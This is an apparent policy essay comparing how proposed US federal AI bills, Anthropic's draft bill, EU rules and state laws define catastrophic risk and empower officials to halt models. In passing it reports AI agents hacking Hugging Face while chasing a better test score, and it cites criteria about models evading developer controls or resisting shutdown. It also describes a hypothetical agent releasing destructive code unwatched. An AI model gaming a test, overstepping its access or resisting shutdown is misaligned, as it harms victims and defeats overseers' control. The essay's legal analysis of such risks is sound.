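The bill doesn't define a cyber weapon, and how far it closes the gap depends on that definition. Almost any definition would include NotPetya, the program that wiped computers around the world in 2017, but not a stolen password. A model that writes a new data-destroying program for a criminal has therefore helped develop a weapon. If the criminal instead has the model log in to a bank with stolen passwords and transfer $1.5 billion, no weapon is involved, although the loss is at least as large. Many real attacks are more like the bank theft,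 and the operators of GTG-1002 relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools.

A developer could also argue that the phrase "not publicly available" excludes help from a chatbot open to everyone. A court should reject this argument, because the weapons item would then not cover the most widely used models.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule might have settled the dispute over Hugging Face. Under the rule, a developer must report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, even if nobody was hurt. But the Act also leaves "loss of control" undefined, so OpenAI might still have argued that agents chasing a better test score were under control.

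#### What the definition would decide

In the state laws, the definition of catastrophic risk determines what companies must write about. The FRONTIER Act would also make it part of the standard for judging whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed evaluator. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

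If a model brought $10 billion in benefits a year and had a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss would be 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. The model would pass because its benefits are ten times as large. Many people would object to a 1 percent chance of disaster every year, especially since the benefits go mainly to the company and its customers while the losses may fall on strangers. The calculation also requires a dollar value for deaths, which the bill doesn't provide. Human-directed attacks would count only if they involved a weapon.

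The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend work on a model, or to stop releasing or using it, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. It would end sooner if the Secretary issued a final order, or seven days after the Secretary ruled on the developer's request for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. A developer that ignored an order could face a cost of $10 million a day, and ignoring one wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison.

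The word "imminent" may add less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Since a catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm, any model that poses a material chance of that harm today arguably poses a "present" risk. On that reading, the Secretary could stop a model long before an attack was close. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but it would have to disregard the bill's own definition.

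The bill would make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would not apply to a danger outside the bill's definition, such as a human-directed attack without a weapon, so the government could use whatever other powers it has against it without the bill's deadlines and hearings.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The accounts mention no equivalent provision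 for murder, assault, extortion or theft.

It is harder to tell from press accounts whether the draft also drops the condition about human oversight. CNA refers only to "a cyberattack". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* refers to cyberattacks that AI powers or enables, which would include attacks that humans direct. But Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that the proposal mirrors language in California's SB 53, where the condition is essential. None of the three mentions oversight, but a summary could easily leave it out, as some summaries of the state laws do.

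Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. To suspend the model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend it.

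A judge would protect companies from an official who wanted to punish them for other reasons. Anthropic has had this kind of dispute with the government, which forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA. But involving a judge would cause delay. The Hugging Face attack lasted about 58 hours after the first server secrets leaked, which is shorter than the evaluator's reporting period alone. A developer would usually stop its own agents much sooner, so the delay matters most when the developer refuses or disagrees.

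Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered but, like Hashim, considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The wording of the bills supports them, because the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and hold a hearing later, while the draft requires the Secretary to go to court first.

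### Other bills in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September 2026, doesn't define a catastrophe. According to Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026), the bill would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding the AI agents on an organisation's network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents.

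The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack and other hacking "without a person ever watching or stepping in", but their announcement mentions no minimum level of harm and no override of state law. The bill concerns organisations that have agents on their networks, while the state laws concern companies that develop the models, so the two could operate side by side.

The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes a narrower power, for systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents. If that is right, officials might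 have to wait for a disaster before they could act. According to Ted Lieu's office, the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

According to Crowell & Moring, two other proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. For a company in Hugging Face's position, a right to sue could be more useful than any change to the definition of catastrophic risk, because the current state frontier laws give victims no compensation.

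Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would define the danger by what a model can do. The criteria in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act include the ability to access secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a human tries to shut the model down. This definition would apply before any attack and regardless of who gives the orders. But models in 2026 already break into secured systems in tests, so the unauthorized-access criterion alone would not distinguish a future superintelligence from a product already on sale.

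In September, senators were also negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). IAPP reported that the negotiators included Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. A duty of care would normally cover any foreseeable harm from carelessness, so the bill might not need to list crimes. It did not pass before the November elections.

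### Whether federal law would displace the state definitions

Congress can override state law, a power called pre-emption. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. These are the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The state definitions would remain in the statutes, but hardly any duties would depend on them.

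California could argue that SB 53's duties, in force since January 2026, are not "new". But the sponsors seem to have meant to include existing duties, because the bill also forbids states to *enforce* such rules, which makes most sense for laws that already exist. The bill would clearly block the additional reporting duties that California is now considering.

States would keep some powers. The July text exempts laws that apply to businesses generally, so California could continue its lawsuit against OpenAI over unfair competition and public nuisance. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas, so the version of the definition in California's Labor Code would probably remain in effect. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue over violations.

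Supporters of federal rules had already disagreed about pre-empting state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override state laws so broadly. That draft would have limited the override to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill has no such limit but covers fewer subjects.

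On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that turns the clause into a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text was not yet public when Broadband Breakfast reported the change in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

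A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Illinois, for example, requires an annual audit and protects whistleblowers, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out help with cyber weapons. A judge could compare the laws as wholes or provision by provision. Under the second approach, the federal definition might replace the state's while the state's other rules stayed in force.

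Anthropic's draft would override state rules on the same three subjects, Business Today reported. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, the company wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law, which its critics dispute. The Senate negotiators' bill would also override state AI laws, according to Stan.

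None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Democrats, who will control both chambers of the new Congress, have largely resisted overriding state protections, but that President Trump opposes anything he thinks could hold back the industry. The new members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53.

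### One attack under each definition

A criminal uses a model to write a program that wipes computers, and he reads and approves its work at every stage. He hides the program in an update to popular accounting software. Nobody is hurt, but repairing the victims' machines and data costs $1.5 billion.

A second case differs only in that no human directs the model. A company's agent writes and releases the same program during an unrelated task while nobody is watching. Staff could have shut the agent down at any time, so it has not evaded their control.

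The table shows whether each definition covers the attack, or the risk of it if the developer should have foreseen it.

| Definition | Criminal approves each stage | No human directs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in the three state laws | No | Yes |
| Systemic risk in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Serious incident in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably, as help with a "cyber weapon" | Yes |
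| Grounds for halting a model in Anthropic's draft | Only if the draft has no human-oversight condition | Yes, if the risk was imminent |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No test of harm | No test of harm |

Of the laws in force, only the state laws treat the same program and the same damage differently, but their dollar figure gives companies a fairly definite limit.

The EU definition covers both versions and would still cover them if the damage were $300 million. It also has no single-incident rule, so a model that enabled a thousand thefts of $2 million each could pose a systemic risk. But companies lose predictability, because two developers could disagree about whether the same model's effect on the market is "significant" without either being plainly wrong. The Commission has to resolve such disagreements, which a smaller regulator might struggle to do.

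The FRONTIER Act would cover the first attack only because the criminal used a destructive program. If he had directed the model to steal the $1.5 billion with passwords, the Act probably would not cover the theft. Replacing "cyber weapon" with "cyberattack" would remove this odd result but would also greatly broaden the emergency power.

That trade-off suggests using different definitions for different consequences. A broad European definition is reasonable for reporting, since an unnecessary incident report takes a company some staff time. But an unnecessary shutdown could cost a company billions and cut off its customers, which justifies a high threshold and quick court review. The FRONTIER Act already makes this distinction to some extent, because a developer would have to report any loss of control, while the Secretary could stop a model only for a catastrophic risk. The state laws use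 nearly the same high threshold for risk assessments and most incident reports, although neither can stop a model.
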